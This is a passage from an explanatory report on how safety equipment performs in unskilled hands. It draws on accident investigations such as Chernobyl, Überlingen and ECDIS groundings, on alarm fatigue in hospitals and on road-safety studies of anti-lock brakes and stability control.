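At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the staff were testing one safety feature when another destroyed the reactor. A reactor needs pumps to cool it even after it shuts down. If the plant lost outside electricity, the diesel generators would take most of a minute to reach full power. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could run the pumps until then as it slowed down. Earlier tests had not succeeded, and the staff tried again on the plant's fourth reactor on the night of 25–26 April 1986.

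The test plan called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. The regional grid controller delayed the test for about nine hours because the grid needed the electricity, which left the test to a night shift that had little time to prepare. Then the power dropped almost to zero. The operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, and they did so by pulling out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. They went ahead with the test anyway. About half a minute after it began, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drives all the rods into the core. Within seconds the power surged and explosions tore the reactor apart.

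The rods helped cause the surge. Each had a section of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started moving down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. With so many rods out, this happened across much of the core at once. In this reactor design, boiling water also tended to raise the power, which boiled more water.

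In 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, largely accepted the Soviet government's account, which blamed the Chernobyl accident on staff breaking the rules. The group revised that view in its 1992 report, INSAG-7, after Soviet specialists produced a more critical analysis. Some of the alleged violations, such as running the reactor at less than 700 megawatts, had not broken any rule in force at the time. Switching off the emergency cooling system had looked reckless but had not affected the outcome. INSAG-7 placed much more weight on the control rods and the physics of the reactor. Specialists had noticed the problem with the rods in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but the designers had not corrected it by 1986.

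INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for departing from the test plan without stopping to consider the consequences, and for having the equivalent of about eight control rods in the core when the rules required at least 15. But nobody had properly explained to the staff that the shutdown system could become dangerous below this minimum, so they understood it mainly as a way to keep the power even across the core. Following the rule would have made the shift safer even if the operators didn't know the reason for it. More skilled operators working from the same manuals might still have pressed the shutdown button, since the manuals gave them no reason not to.

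Two workers died that night, and another 28 plant staff and emergency workers died of acute radiation sickness within months. A group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people.

### Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, gives the pilots a spoken instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". TCAS is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart.

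On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. A Swiss company controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of the radar system out of its normal mode, so he had no visual warning of the conflict. The telephone lines were also faulty, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through to him.

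The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but a more senior pilot answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, then repeated his order and misreported the Boeing's position. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

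The Tupolev's crew heard the warning and understood the words, but they had no firm rule that TCAS overrides a controller. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, listed their descent against the TCAS instruction among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late reaction. It also found that the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradicted one another. The Tupolev's operations manual treated obeying air traffic control as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, so a crew that took it literally could reasonably have descended.

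In January 2001, before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after a controller's order and TCAS disagreed and one crew followed the controller. Dozens of people were hurt when that crew dived at the last moment. The international rules became clear only after Überlingen, and a pilot must now follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite.

TCAS may have made this particular encounter worse. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if neither aircraft had carried the device and the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely beneath it. The device would also have worked if the Tupolev's crew had done nothing at all, since the Boeing was already moving out of the way. It could cause a collision only because one crew obeyed it and the other did the opposite. The skill of one crew was no protection,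 and the Boeing's pilots, who followed the instruction correctly, died with everyone else. (This doesn't count against TCAS as a whole, because the encounters in which it prevents a collision produce no wreckage.)

### Lifeboats

A ship's lifeboat usually hangs from two wires, with a hook at each end. The crew must release both hooks at the same time, and older designs allowed this only when the boat was afloat and the wires were slack. In March 1980, the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating accommodation platform in the North Sea, capsized in a storm and 123 people died. The people aboard had trouble releasing some of the lifeboats because heavy waves kept pulling the wires tight.

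International rules then required new ships to have hooks that the crew could also open under load. These hooks solved the problem on the Kielland, but they can also open while the boat is hanging high above the sea, if a worn part slips, if someone pulls the lever too early, or if the crew did not fully reset the hook when they last recovered the boat. A badly reset hook can look almost the same as a properly closed one, and the boat may hang from it for months before falling.

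In 2001, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents involving lifeboats and their launching gear. The accidents it had recorded over about ten years had killed 12 professional seafarers and injured 87. Those deaths made up 16% of all the deaths on merchant ships that it had recorded. They happened during drills and tests, while experienced, qualified seafarers were doing or supervising the work.

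This makes it hard to blame ordinary incompetence. The reviewers thought much of the equipment was too complicated and that crews needed better training and clearer manuals, but they also criticised the designs. They recommended that the international authorities study whether ships needed lifeboats in their existing form. Later research for the UK's maritime safety agency concluded that many of the hooks met the regulations but might still be inherently unsafe. Regulators eventually made shipowners modify or replace hooks that failed a stricter standard.

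Other lifeboat accidents were unrelated to how the crew handled the hooks. In 2013, a corroded wire broke during a drill on the cruise ship Thomson Majesty in the Canary Islands, and five crew members died when the lifeboat fell.

The review counted deaths in lifeboat drills. Judging the overall risk requires comparing those deaths with the number of people lifeboats save in real evacuations. International guidance now lets crews in drills lower the boat empty first, or without its full complement. This protects them during the drill but leaves them somewhat less familiar with what they would have to do in an evacuation.

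### Which skill was missing?

In the lifeboat accidents, the missing skill was often setting up the equipment. A crew has to know what a fully closed hook looks like and check it every time, much as a navigator has to check an electronic chart's settings. Training could improve this case more easily than the other four, but a hook that clearly shows whether it is closed would help more than training.

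The operators at Three Mile Island had trouble operating the system, particularly recognising when to leave it alone. They needed to understand why the pressurizer level could rise during a leak. More practice of their usual routine might have made them cut back the pumps even faster.

The Tupolev's pilots at Überlingen, and perhaps the civilians on Nerpa, had trouble acting on a warning. The pilots could fly the manoeuvre but needed to know which instruction to obey. The civilians needed a drilled response they could carry out half asleep, and an alarm early enough for that response to help.

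The Chernobyl operators made serious errors before the shutdown, but pressing the emergency shutdown button was the right response according to their training. They needed to know about a defect in the safety system. The first pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX also lacked information they needed, because their manuals did not describe the software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

Somebody outside the crew had already seen the problem in all of these cases except perhaps Nerpa, where the reports are less certain. The memo about Davis-Besse, for example, was more than a year old when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps.

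## What happens when safety equipment is set up wrongly?

A wrong setting on safety equipment often has no immediate effect that would reveal it, even though people usually set the equipment up in advance, when they have more time to avoid mistakes than a crew in an emergency. Someone who aims a fire extinguisher badly can see that the fire is still burning, but an officer with a dead alarm sees and hears exactly what they would if the alarm worked and there were no danger. The setting can stay wrong for months, and the crew keeps relying on the equipment as much as before even though it is less effective. Misconfiguration therefore raises the break-even skill.

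### How an electronic chart warns of shallow water

The best-documented cases come from ships, because investigators can often read the settings after an accident. Many ships have replaced paper charts with an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which continuously shows the ship's position on a digital chart. It also has several functions meant to keep the ship from running aground.

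The main setting is the **safety contour**, a line on the chart between water that is deep enough for the ship and water that may not be. An officer chooses the depth by adding a margin to how far the ship extends below the surface. Digital charts contain lines only at certain depths, so if there is no line at the chosen depth, the system uses the next deeper one. In an example from Admiralty (2026), the UK's official chart publisher, an officer enters 6.5 metres on a chart with lines at 5 and 10 metres, and the system uses the 10-metre line. An alarm should sound when the ship is about to cross this line, but on some models the officer also has to set how far ahead the system checks.

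During planning, the **route check** searches a strip on both sides of the planned route and lists where the route crosses the safety contour or passes over other dangers. The **grounding alarm** on the model aboard the tanker Ovit went off when the charted depth at the ship's own position fell below a separate setting, the safety depth, by which time the ship may have only minutes left before grounding.

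### CFL Performer

The cargo ship CFL Performer ran aground on Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, on the afternoon of 12 May 2008, in fine weather and a calm sea. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008) traces the accident to a change of plan the evening before, when the master wanted to arrive an hour earlier so as not to miss high water. The chief officer drew a new route in about five minutes and looked along each leg for hazards, but he used a scale at which the shallows were hard to see. The ship needed about 6 metres of water, and most of the bank had much less than 5.

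Nobody ran the route check. The route's name stayed red on the display, a sign that the route crossed the safety contour or another danger, but the original route's name had also been red. The officers reported that the contour was set at 30 metres, the default. Most routes through the shallow southern North Sea would probably cross a 30-metre contour, so the officers may have come to see red as normal.

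The safety contour alarm never sounded during the voyage because nobody had set the "watch vector", the time and angle that define how far ahead the system checks. This may have concealed the other wrong setting, the 30-metre safety contour. With the watch vector set, the alarm would probably have sounded so often at 30 metres that somebody would have asked why.

The officer on watch relied on other alarms, which alerted him when it was time to turn or when the ship strayed more than 185 metres from its route. He presumed the ship was safe within that distance and spent much of the watch preparing for audits. The ship was running aground when the master felt unusual vibrations and called the officer, who looked at the display and reported no cause for concern. It floated off 15 minutes later, undamaged.

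None of the three officers who kept watch had been on an ECDIS course. The installer had trained the ship's original officers in two sessions of four to five hours, but nobody trained the officers who joined later. They had a manual of more than 600 pages. None of them knew what the safety contour was for, how to set a watch vector or how to use the route check. A course might not have prevented the accident, since the officers of the Ovit had taken two before their own accident.

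### Ovit

The Ovit was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy when it ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013. Its route passed over the bank. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) found that the master and all the deck officers had attended a general course on the electronic chart system (ECDIS) and another on the exact model aboard. Even so, several of the system's settings were wrong when the ship ran aground.

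| Setting | What investigators found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | 30 metres, the manufacturer's default | Much safe water looked unsafe, and crossing the line became routine |
| Permitted distance from the route | Zero | Off-route alarms were frequent and told the officers nothing |
| Highlighting of dangers ahead | "Never" | This almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm |
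| Automatic choice of the best chart | Off | The ship used a 1:350,000 chart although it had a 1:45,000 one |
| Sound output | Not configured | Alarms appeared on the screen in silence |

The company's formula gave the Ovit a safety contour of 13.35 metres, for which the system would have used the 20-metre line. In a reconstruction, the grounding alarm went off seven minutes before the ship hit the bank. On the actual voyage, the alarm could only have appeared as a line of text. The chief officer, who was on watch, thought the engines had failed and did not realise the ship was aground until 19 minutes after it stopped.

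The route check might not have helped. MAIB's investigators found a clear statement on its results page that the route was unsafe, with the Varne Bank among the listed hazards. The words "no alarms" also appeared lower down, referring to the system's data inputs. When the investigators showed the page to the ship's officers, the officers took those words to mean that the route had no hazards.

It is unclear who was responsible for the alarm's missing sound. The installer had certified in 2011 that the configuration was complete, and MAIB could not establish whether the sound had ever worked or whether somebody had tampered with it later. The officers had worked without it for a considerable time and had not reported it. A safety equipment survey two months before the accident found nothing wrong with the navigation equipment. An industry inspection ten days before the accident found an out-of-date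 book and a faulty compass repeater, but not the silent alarm. MAIB thought that few such inspectors had even a basic understanding of ECDIS.

The training had evidently not worked. The master had trained alongside junior officers and was too embarrassed to ask questions, so he could not check their work. But the accident also had causes that had little to do with the settings. An inexperienced third officer planned the route without supervision, and nobody else checked it. The lights marking the bank would have been visible about 25 minutes before the grounding, but the chief officer did not act on them.

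An audible alarm did sound ashore, at Dover Coastguard, 23 minutes before the grounding, when the ship's projected path entered a warning zone around the bank. An unqualified and unsupervised operator cleared it from a menu and went back to a radio call with another ship.

Neither grounding proves that the crew would have been safer without an ECDIS. A careless officer can also plot a route across a sandbank on a paper chart, and some of the shallowest patches on CFL Performer's route would have been visible whatever the settings. But an electronic chart, unlike a paper one, can hide charted features depending on its settings. In January 2008, a passenger ferry hit a submerged wreck near Dover that its electronic chart did not show because of the settings in use. The Ovit carried no paper charts that the crew could have checked against its display.

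### Why navigators silence the alarms

Other ships had the same faults. When the bulk carrier CSL Thames grounded off Scotland in 2011, its audible alarm was not working and its safety contour did not suit the voyage. According to MAIB, nobody on the bridge knew the system well enough to question why no alarm had sounded.

The Muros, another bulk carrier, grounded on Haisborough Sand in 2016 and stayed there for six days. According to MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017), the route check had flagged the dangers over the bank and the ship had crossed the 10-metre safety contour, but the second officer acted on neither warning. MAIB also reported that somebody had turned off the audible alarm. This is unlikely to have been an oversight, because they used software that normally only service engineers open.

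British and Danish investigators studied whether ordinary crews did such things too. MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) drew mainly on interviews with 155 users and on observations aboard 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018. Such a study can explain behaviour well but can't give reliable rates for the world's ships. The two chief investigators nevertheless said in their joint statement, DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), that most operators disabled or ignored the alarms, and that frequent false alarms had eroded confidence in them.

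The navigators had reasons. Near a port, a chart with few depth lines may have none that separates safe from unsafe water. If the only choice is between 10 and 20 metres, a ship that needs 11 has to use the 20-metre line and may spend the whole approach on the shallow side of it, which sets off alarms when the crew is busiest. Maritime Cyprus, reproducing the study's findings, also reports that route checks generated so many trivial alerts that planners ignored them or risked missing the serious ones.

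Many of those interviewed also had a limited understanding of the system. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, the study's full text, describes officers who hesitated to change settings during a voyage because they weren't sure what would happen. One looked up "guard zone" in the manual, which listed the function only as "lookahead". The officers valued the continuous display of the ship's position most and rarely found it wrong. Some were sceptical of the alerts but had unfounded confidence in other information on the screen.

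The investigators could understand why crews silenced alarms when approaching a port, since people are looking out of the window then anyway. They found it harder to understand in open water, where alarms are rarer and an officer may be alone on watch. A likely explanation is that crews disable alarms during a noisy approach and don't turn them back on afterwards.

Other surveys suggest that these habits are common. The study cites a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners in which 45% of respondents, and 60% of third officers, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating. In *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, most respondents thought that ECDIS improved safety, but they used the safety contour inconsistently. In its *Maritime safety awareness bulletin*, the Australian regulator AMSA attributed 23 of 502 ship detentions, about 5%, to ECDIS deficiencies linked to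 officers' unfamiliarity with the system.

The problem persists, although general ECDIS training is now compulsory. In April 2026, Admiralty described wrong safety and alarm settings as a recurring theme across more than 5,000 crew assessments by the insurer NorthStandard since early 2024. In August, Admiralty wrote that many systems still default to a safety contour of 30 metres, and that over two thirds of bridge teams could not configure the contour correctly. The two-thirds figure needs some caution, because Marine Link's *Many Bridge Teams Struggle with ECDIS Functions* (2026) gives it as the share who could not identify chart updates.

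### Hospital pumps and monitors

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also holds a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits that the hospital chooses. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a "soft" limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a "hard" limit, the pump blocks it. But the nurse can often skip the library and enter only a rate and a volume, and then the pump doesn't check the dose against the drug's limits. If the nurse selects the wrong drug or concentration, the pump checks the dose against the wrong limits.

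In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) switched the pumps' dose warnings on and off in alternating periods for heart surgery patients. There were 2.03 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings off and 2.41 with them on, a difference that could easily be chance. Nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions. The researchers thought this and other poor compliance partly explained why the warnings had no measurable benefit. A hospital that assumed such pumps were preventing overdoses would have been overconfident, though the trial doesn't show that the warnings did harm.

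Later studies found many errors but little serious danger. *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (Schnock et al., 2017) found at least one error in 60% of 1,164 observed administrations of drugs and fluids in ten American hospitals. Many were labelling errors or cases in which staff bypassed the pump or its library, and few could have hurt the patient. Bypassing the library removes a protection, but this can hurt the patient only if the nurse also enters a dangerous dose. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons et al., 2018), which counted departures from hospital policy separately, covered 2,008 infusions given with various kinds of equipment at 16 English hospitals. It found errors in 11.5% and potentially harmful errors in 1.1%. The apparent size of the problem therefore depends heavily on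 what researchers count.

Bedside monitors very often sound alarms, which go off when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood oxygen goes outside set limits. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the problem of alarm fatigue with physiologic monitor devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Most were silent messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. If each took a minute to check, the checks would take up about a quarter of the nurse's shift.

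The researchers also examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. They blamed a combination of unsuitable settings, the patients' conditions and faults in the monitors' software, so better set-up alone would not have solved the problem. A systematic review by Paine and colleagues (2016) found that from under 1% to 36% of monitor alarms required any action, depending on the study and type of ward.

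**Alarm fatigue** is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no response. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. Nurses with many alarms may also have been busier, so the study doesn't prove that the alarms changed their attitude.

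Hospital staff can also turn alarms down or off, as navigators do. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reviewed 98 alarm-related incidents reported to it between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Staff had inappropriately turned alarms off in 36 incidents, and alarm settings were wrong in 21. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so these numbers don't measure how common they are.

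### The Target breach and badly configured firewalls

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. The company had recently installed a detection tool from the security firm FireEye. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014), the tool detected the thieves' software on 30 November, before they began sending card data out of the network. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not stop the attack. Target later said its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

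The same article reported that the tool could have deleted the software automatically, but that Target's security team had turned this function off. The evidence for that is thin. Bloomberg attributed it to two unnamed people who had audited the tool's performance after the breach. Staff of a US Senate committee repeated it in a report later that month, but they relied on press accounts for what happened inside the company.

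Even if the claim is true, the setting was not a misconfiguration in the sense used here, because the team would have chosen it knowingly. A security chief at another company told Bloomberg that teams commonly want to make the final decision themselves. Automatic deletion can remove a harmless program that a shop needs, which would be a harmful activation. The choice was defensible, but it made the tool's value depend on whether the people reading the alerts could recognise a serious one.

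Firewalls, which allow or block traffic between computer networks according to a list of rules, provide clearer evidence about set-up. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked the rules of 37 firewalls from working organisations for 12 well-known errors. Nearly 80% had gross mistakes, such as rules that let any type of traffic in from outside or that left the firewall itself open to insecure access. Firewalls with more complicated rule sets had more errors. Wool's 2010 follow-up of 84 firewalls from two manufacturers again found poor configurations and the same link with complexity. The samples were not random, and an error does not necessarily lead to a break-in, but the owners presumably believed that their firewalls were blocking this traffic.

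### Options, defaults, alarms and tests

Complicated settings probably cause many of these errors, though Wool's correlation can't prove it, since large organisations may have both longer rule sets and messier networks. The number of options probably matters less than whether the person choosing can tell which ones are important. On the Ovit's system, the safety contour was one of several similar-looking boxes on a page, and some of the others only changed the colours.

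People who don't understand a setting tend to leave it at the default. A manufacturer may choose a default depth of 30 metres because it seems cautious and suits almost any ship. In shallow seas, however, this setting marks so much of the water as dangerous that the warning is useless. An overly cautious default can therefore become unsafe if people respond by ignoring the alarm.

Safety equipment that is set up wrongly can produce false alarms, which people then silence. This second misconfiguration makes the equipment appear to work better than before, because it has stopped interrupting them. A company that chooses the sensitivity of an AI filter, or has to read the alerts from AI monitoring, may be tempted to do the same.

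A test after set-up can stop this sequence, but only if it checks the setting that is wrong. On the Ovit, setting off one alarm and listening for it would have revealed the missing sound within a minute, but not the wrong safety contour. To find that, an officer could have planned a trial route across a known sandbank, run the route check and asked a colleague to explain the results.

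## Do safety systems help on average, even in untrained hands?

Accident reports can't show whether safety systems help on average, because investigators write them when equipment fails or does harm, and hardly ever when it works. For example, a hypothetical device faces 1,000 situations that would each otherwise end in an accident. It prevents 900 of the accidents, fails to prevent 90 and makes the other 10 worse. Investigators would then write 100 reports, all unfavourable, even though the device prevented 90% of the accidents. The deaths in lifeboat drills come from records with this bias, while a manufacturer's collection of rescue stories is biased in the equipment's favour.

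A fair test would compare similar people in similar danger, with and without the system, and count every outcome, including harm the system caused. Isolating the effect of skill would require making this comparison separately for trained and untrained people. The comparison among untrained people matters most here. Studies that make both comparisons are very rare, but researchers have measured the effects of several safety systems when used by ordinary drivers and bystanders, and those averages include the people who used them badly.

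### Anti-lock brakes

A driver who brakes hard in an emergency often locks the wheels, so that they slide instead of turning. The driver can't steer if the front wheels lock, and the car can spin if the rear ones do. Anti-lock brakes detect a wheel that is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second. The driver has to press the pedal hard and keep pressing, but many drivers had learned to pump it on slippery roads.

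Anti-lock brakes did very well on the test track, where the drivers were experts who knew how to use them. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a US government evaluation, reports that no vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel anti-lock brakes. With the system off, vehicles did so in 72 of 88 stops on one especially slippery surface. The system typically shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

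The results on the road were much worse. In December 1994, the road safety agency NHTSA published an analysis of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. To get round the selection problem, its researchers compared various cars' last two model years without anti-lock brakes to their first two with them. They used collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes should hardly affect, as a stand-in for the amount of driving.

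The cars without anti-lock brakes had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 fatal dry-road collisions, a ratio of 0.422. The cars with them had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540, which is 28% higher. By the same method, fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, and those with pedestrians, cyclists, animals or trains fell by 27%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

A second analysis, by IIHS (1996), a research institute funded by American insurers, also found a 28% rise in run-off-road crashes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were significantly more likely to have crashes that killed their own occupants, and somewhat less likely to have crashes that killed anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Says Death More Likely With Anti-Lock Brakes* reports the institute's estimate that an occupant's risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash was 45% higher than in the same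 car with ordinary brakes. If these findings are right, some of the danger had shifted from other people to the occupants of cars with anti-lock brakes.

Safety researchers proposed several explanations. Drivers might have lifted their foot when they felt the pedal shudder, which is normal when anti-lock brakes engage, or pumped the pedal out of habit. They might also have driven more aggressively because they trusted the brakes (risk compensation). Panicked drivers might have steered off the road. A driver who slams on ordinary brakes and wrenches the steering wheel slides straight ahead, but a car with anti-lock brakes still turns. Once the car left the road, its longer stopping distance on loose surfaces could have made things worse. Finally, the early systems might have had faults, or manufacturers might have made the cars more powerful or sportier when they added anti-lock brakes.

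The agency tested these ideas for several years with driving simulators, interviews, crash reviews and observation of ordinary drivers. It found little sign of riskier driving. NHTSA researchers measured speeds on the road and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to Kahane and Dang, the only significant problem the agency identified was that owners lacked knowledge and experience of the system. In 1995, the agency, carmakers and insurers began teaching the public to "stomp, stay, and steer".

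The increase in run-off-road crashes later shrank and was no longer significant when IIHS studied the same models and model years in crashes from 1996 to 1998. The cars had not changed, so the difference probably came from their drivers, although some of the cars would also have passed to new owners.

Kahane and Dang thought it was premature to conclude that the problem had gone away. The follow-up studies each covered only two or three years of crashes. Many cars had also gained frontal airbags at about the same time as anti-lock brakes, so some of the lives that airbags saved would have counted in favour of the brakes. Their own analysis covered 1995 to 2007 and corrected for airbags. Fatal run-off-road crashes were still 9% more common in cars with anti-lock brakes, and 34% more common on wet, snowy or icy roads. Fatal crashes overall were 1% less common, a difference indistinguishable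 from zero. The brakes did reduce the total number of crashes, by 6% in cars and 8% in vans, pickups and SUVs, and crashes with non-fatal injuries fell by about as much.

Nobody has a convincing explanation for the remaining 9%. Newer cars with the latest anti-lock brakes showed about the same increase as older ones, so better technology probably doesn't account for the improvement since the early 1990s. Kahane and Dang suggested that some drivers still didn't know how to use the brakes, or had little practice because the system so rarely activates. This is Bainbridge's point about rare demands. They also offered an explanation unrelated to ignorance, which is that hard braking on a wet road uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a sideways slide that anti-lock brakes can't correct.

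### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control was designed to correct such slides. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to spin, or to plough straight on through a bend, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. Unlike anti-lock brakes, which work only when the driver brakes, it can act before the driver notices any danger. According to Kahane's *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (2014), drivers are often unaware that it has intervened. They still have to steer, but they don't need to learn a new technique.

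Kahane used the same kind of comparison as the studies of anti-lock brakes. Among 58 car models, the versions without stability control had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 crashes that the system should hardly affect. The versions with it had 98 and 986, so the ratio of rollovers to those other crashes was about 60% lower. The table compares the two systems in cars, although the crash categories differ slightly between the two evaluations.

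| Type of fatal crash | Anti-lock brakes | Stability control |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road, or other single-vehicle crashes | 9% more | 38% fewer |
| Rollovers | 11% more (could be chance) | 60% fewer |
| Collisions with other vehicles where the driver was at fault | 4% fewer (could be chance) | 16% fewer |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 13% fewer | No clear effect |

Some of the difference must be physical, because stability control corrects a kind of skid that anti-lock brakes could not stop. Carmakers may also have changed other features when they added it. Kahane reduced this problem by using at most six model years of each car and, for rollovers, excluding data where protective curtain airbags arrived at the same time. Even so, the reductions are far larger than such changes would plausibly explain, and they happened without a public campaign to teach drivers a technique.

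Stability control uses the hardware of anti-lock brakes, so every car with stability control also has anti-lock brakes. Kahane and Dang estimated from earlier data that the two systems together cut fatal crashes by 15% in cars and 27% in larger passenger vehicles. The equipment had become more complicated, but it required less skill from the driver.

### Defibrillators for public use

A defibrillator gives an electric shock that can restore a normal rhythm when the heart is quivering instead of pumping blood. The patient's chances of survival fall with every minute of delay. An automated external defibrillator is a portable version for people without medical training. It gives spoken instructions, reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and determines whether a shock is needed, so the rescuer doesn't have to interpret the rhythm.

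Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004), in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a trial of defibrillators at 993 sites or groups of sites, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, in 24 regions of the United States and Canada. Volunteers at all of them learned to recognise a cardiac arrest, call 911 and perform CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths). At a randomly chosen half, the volunteers also received defibrillators and learned to use them.

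At the sites with CPR alone, 15 people survived to leave hospital after 107 confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 30 after 128 at the sites with defibrillators. The researchers compared numbers of survivors rather than survival rates because they expected a selection problem even in a randomised trial. Volunteers with a defibrillator might be more willing to respond to a collapse and report it, and the device's recording would help doctors confirm that the heart had stopped. More deaths at the CPR-only sites would then go uncounted, making the survival rate there look better than it was. The sites with defibrillators did report more medical emergencies, an average of 2.02 a year against 1.81.

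In this trial, the devices gave no inappropriate shocks, although more than 11,000 volunteers had access to about 1,600 of them for nearly two years on average. The recorded harms were mostly temporary distress among volunteers and thefts of the equipment.

The estimate of the benefit is less certain because it depends on 15 extra survivors. The true effect could range from a 7% increase in survivors to nearly four times as many. The sites with defibrillators averaged 23 volunteers, against about 18 at the other sites, so extra helpers may account for some of the gain. They are less likely to be the main reason, though, because bystanders performed CPR about equally often in both groups. Defibrillator manufacturers supplied the equipment and helped pay for the trial.

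Even trained volunteers often failed to use the defibrillator. At the sites that had one, about half of the patients who received shocks got them only from the ambulance service. Even so, twice as many patients survived as at the sites without defibrillators. If rescuers never fetched the device, they could still give CPR and wait for the ambulance, as at the other sites, so the patient was no worse off. There were also almost no harmful activations, so the skill needed for the defibrillators to do more good than harm was probably close to zero.

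The defibrillators didn't help in residential buildings, where only one person in each group survived a confirmed arrest. This was probably because people there took longer to recognise the problem and reach the patient, a delay that the device's spoken instructions can't shorten.

Because all the volunteers had training, the trial doesn't show what an untrained bystander would do. A small University of Washington study came closer by comparing schoolchildren with paramedics and emergency medical technicians in simulated cardiac arrests. According to CBS News, there were 15 children, and someone briefly explained to them how to remove the pads and where to place them. Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly* puts the instruction at one minute, though Contemporary Pediatrics' *The Shocking Truth* calls the children untrained. The children took an average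 of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for the professionals.

A delay of 23 seconds is small compared with the several minutes an ambulance usually takes to arrive. But the children knew they were there to use a defibrillator, so the study didn't test whether they would recognise a cardiac arrest or be too frightened to help. The study suggests that when the device interprets the heart rhythm, a minute of teaching can cover the rest of the technical task.

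### Child car seats

Users have to fit a car seat correctly themselves, and the American survey of 2011 found mistakes with nearly half of those in use. Even so, federal researchers have long estimated that, compared with no restraint, car seats reduce the risk of death in passenger cars by 71% for babies under one and by 54% for children aged one to four. These figures come from real crashes, so they already include the effects of ordinary mistakes.

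In *Effectiveness of Child Safety Seats vs Seat Belts in Reducing Risk for Death in Children Aged 2 to 6 Years* (2006), Elliott and colleagues estimated that car seats reduced the risk of death by 28% compared with seat belts when not seriously misused (for example, left unattached to the car or used without the harness). Including cases of serious misuse lowered the estimate to 21%.

So the seats seem to keep most of their advantage over belts even when the average includes seriously misused seats. A seat that is an inch too loose probably still gives substantial protection, but one that isn't attached to anything may give none. If only a small minority of seats were unattached, the children in them could have been worse off than with a belt without changing the average much.

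### Has any study found unskilled users worse off?

The clearest claim of this kind comes from a 2002 analysis of anti-lock brakes by Harless and Hoffer, which Kahane and Dang discuss. Between 1993 and 1995, drivers who had been drinking had 64% more fatal crashes in cars with anti-lock brakes than expected from the record of the same models without them. Drivers who had not been drinking had 11% fewer. Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinking drivers were at first especially unaware of how to use the brakes, or unable to do so. The excess had disappeared by 1996 to 1998.

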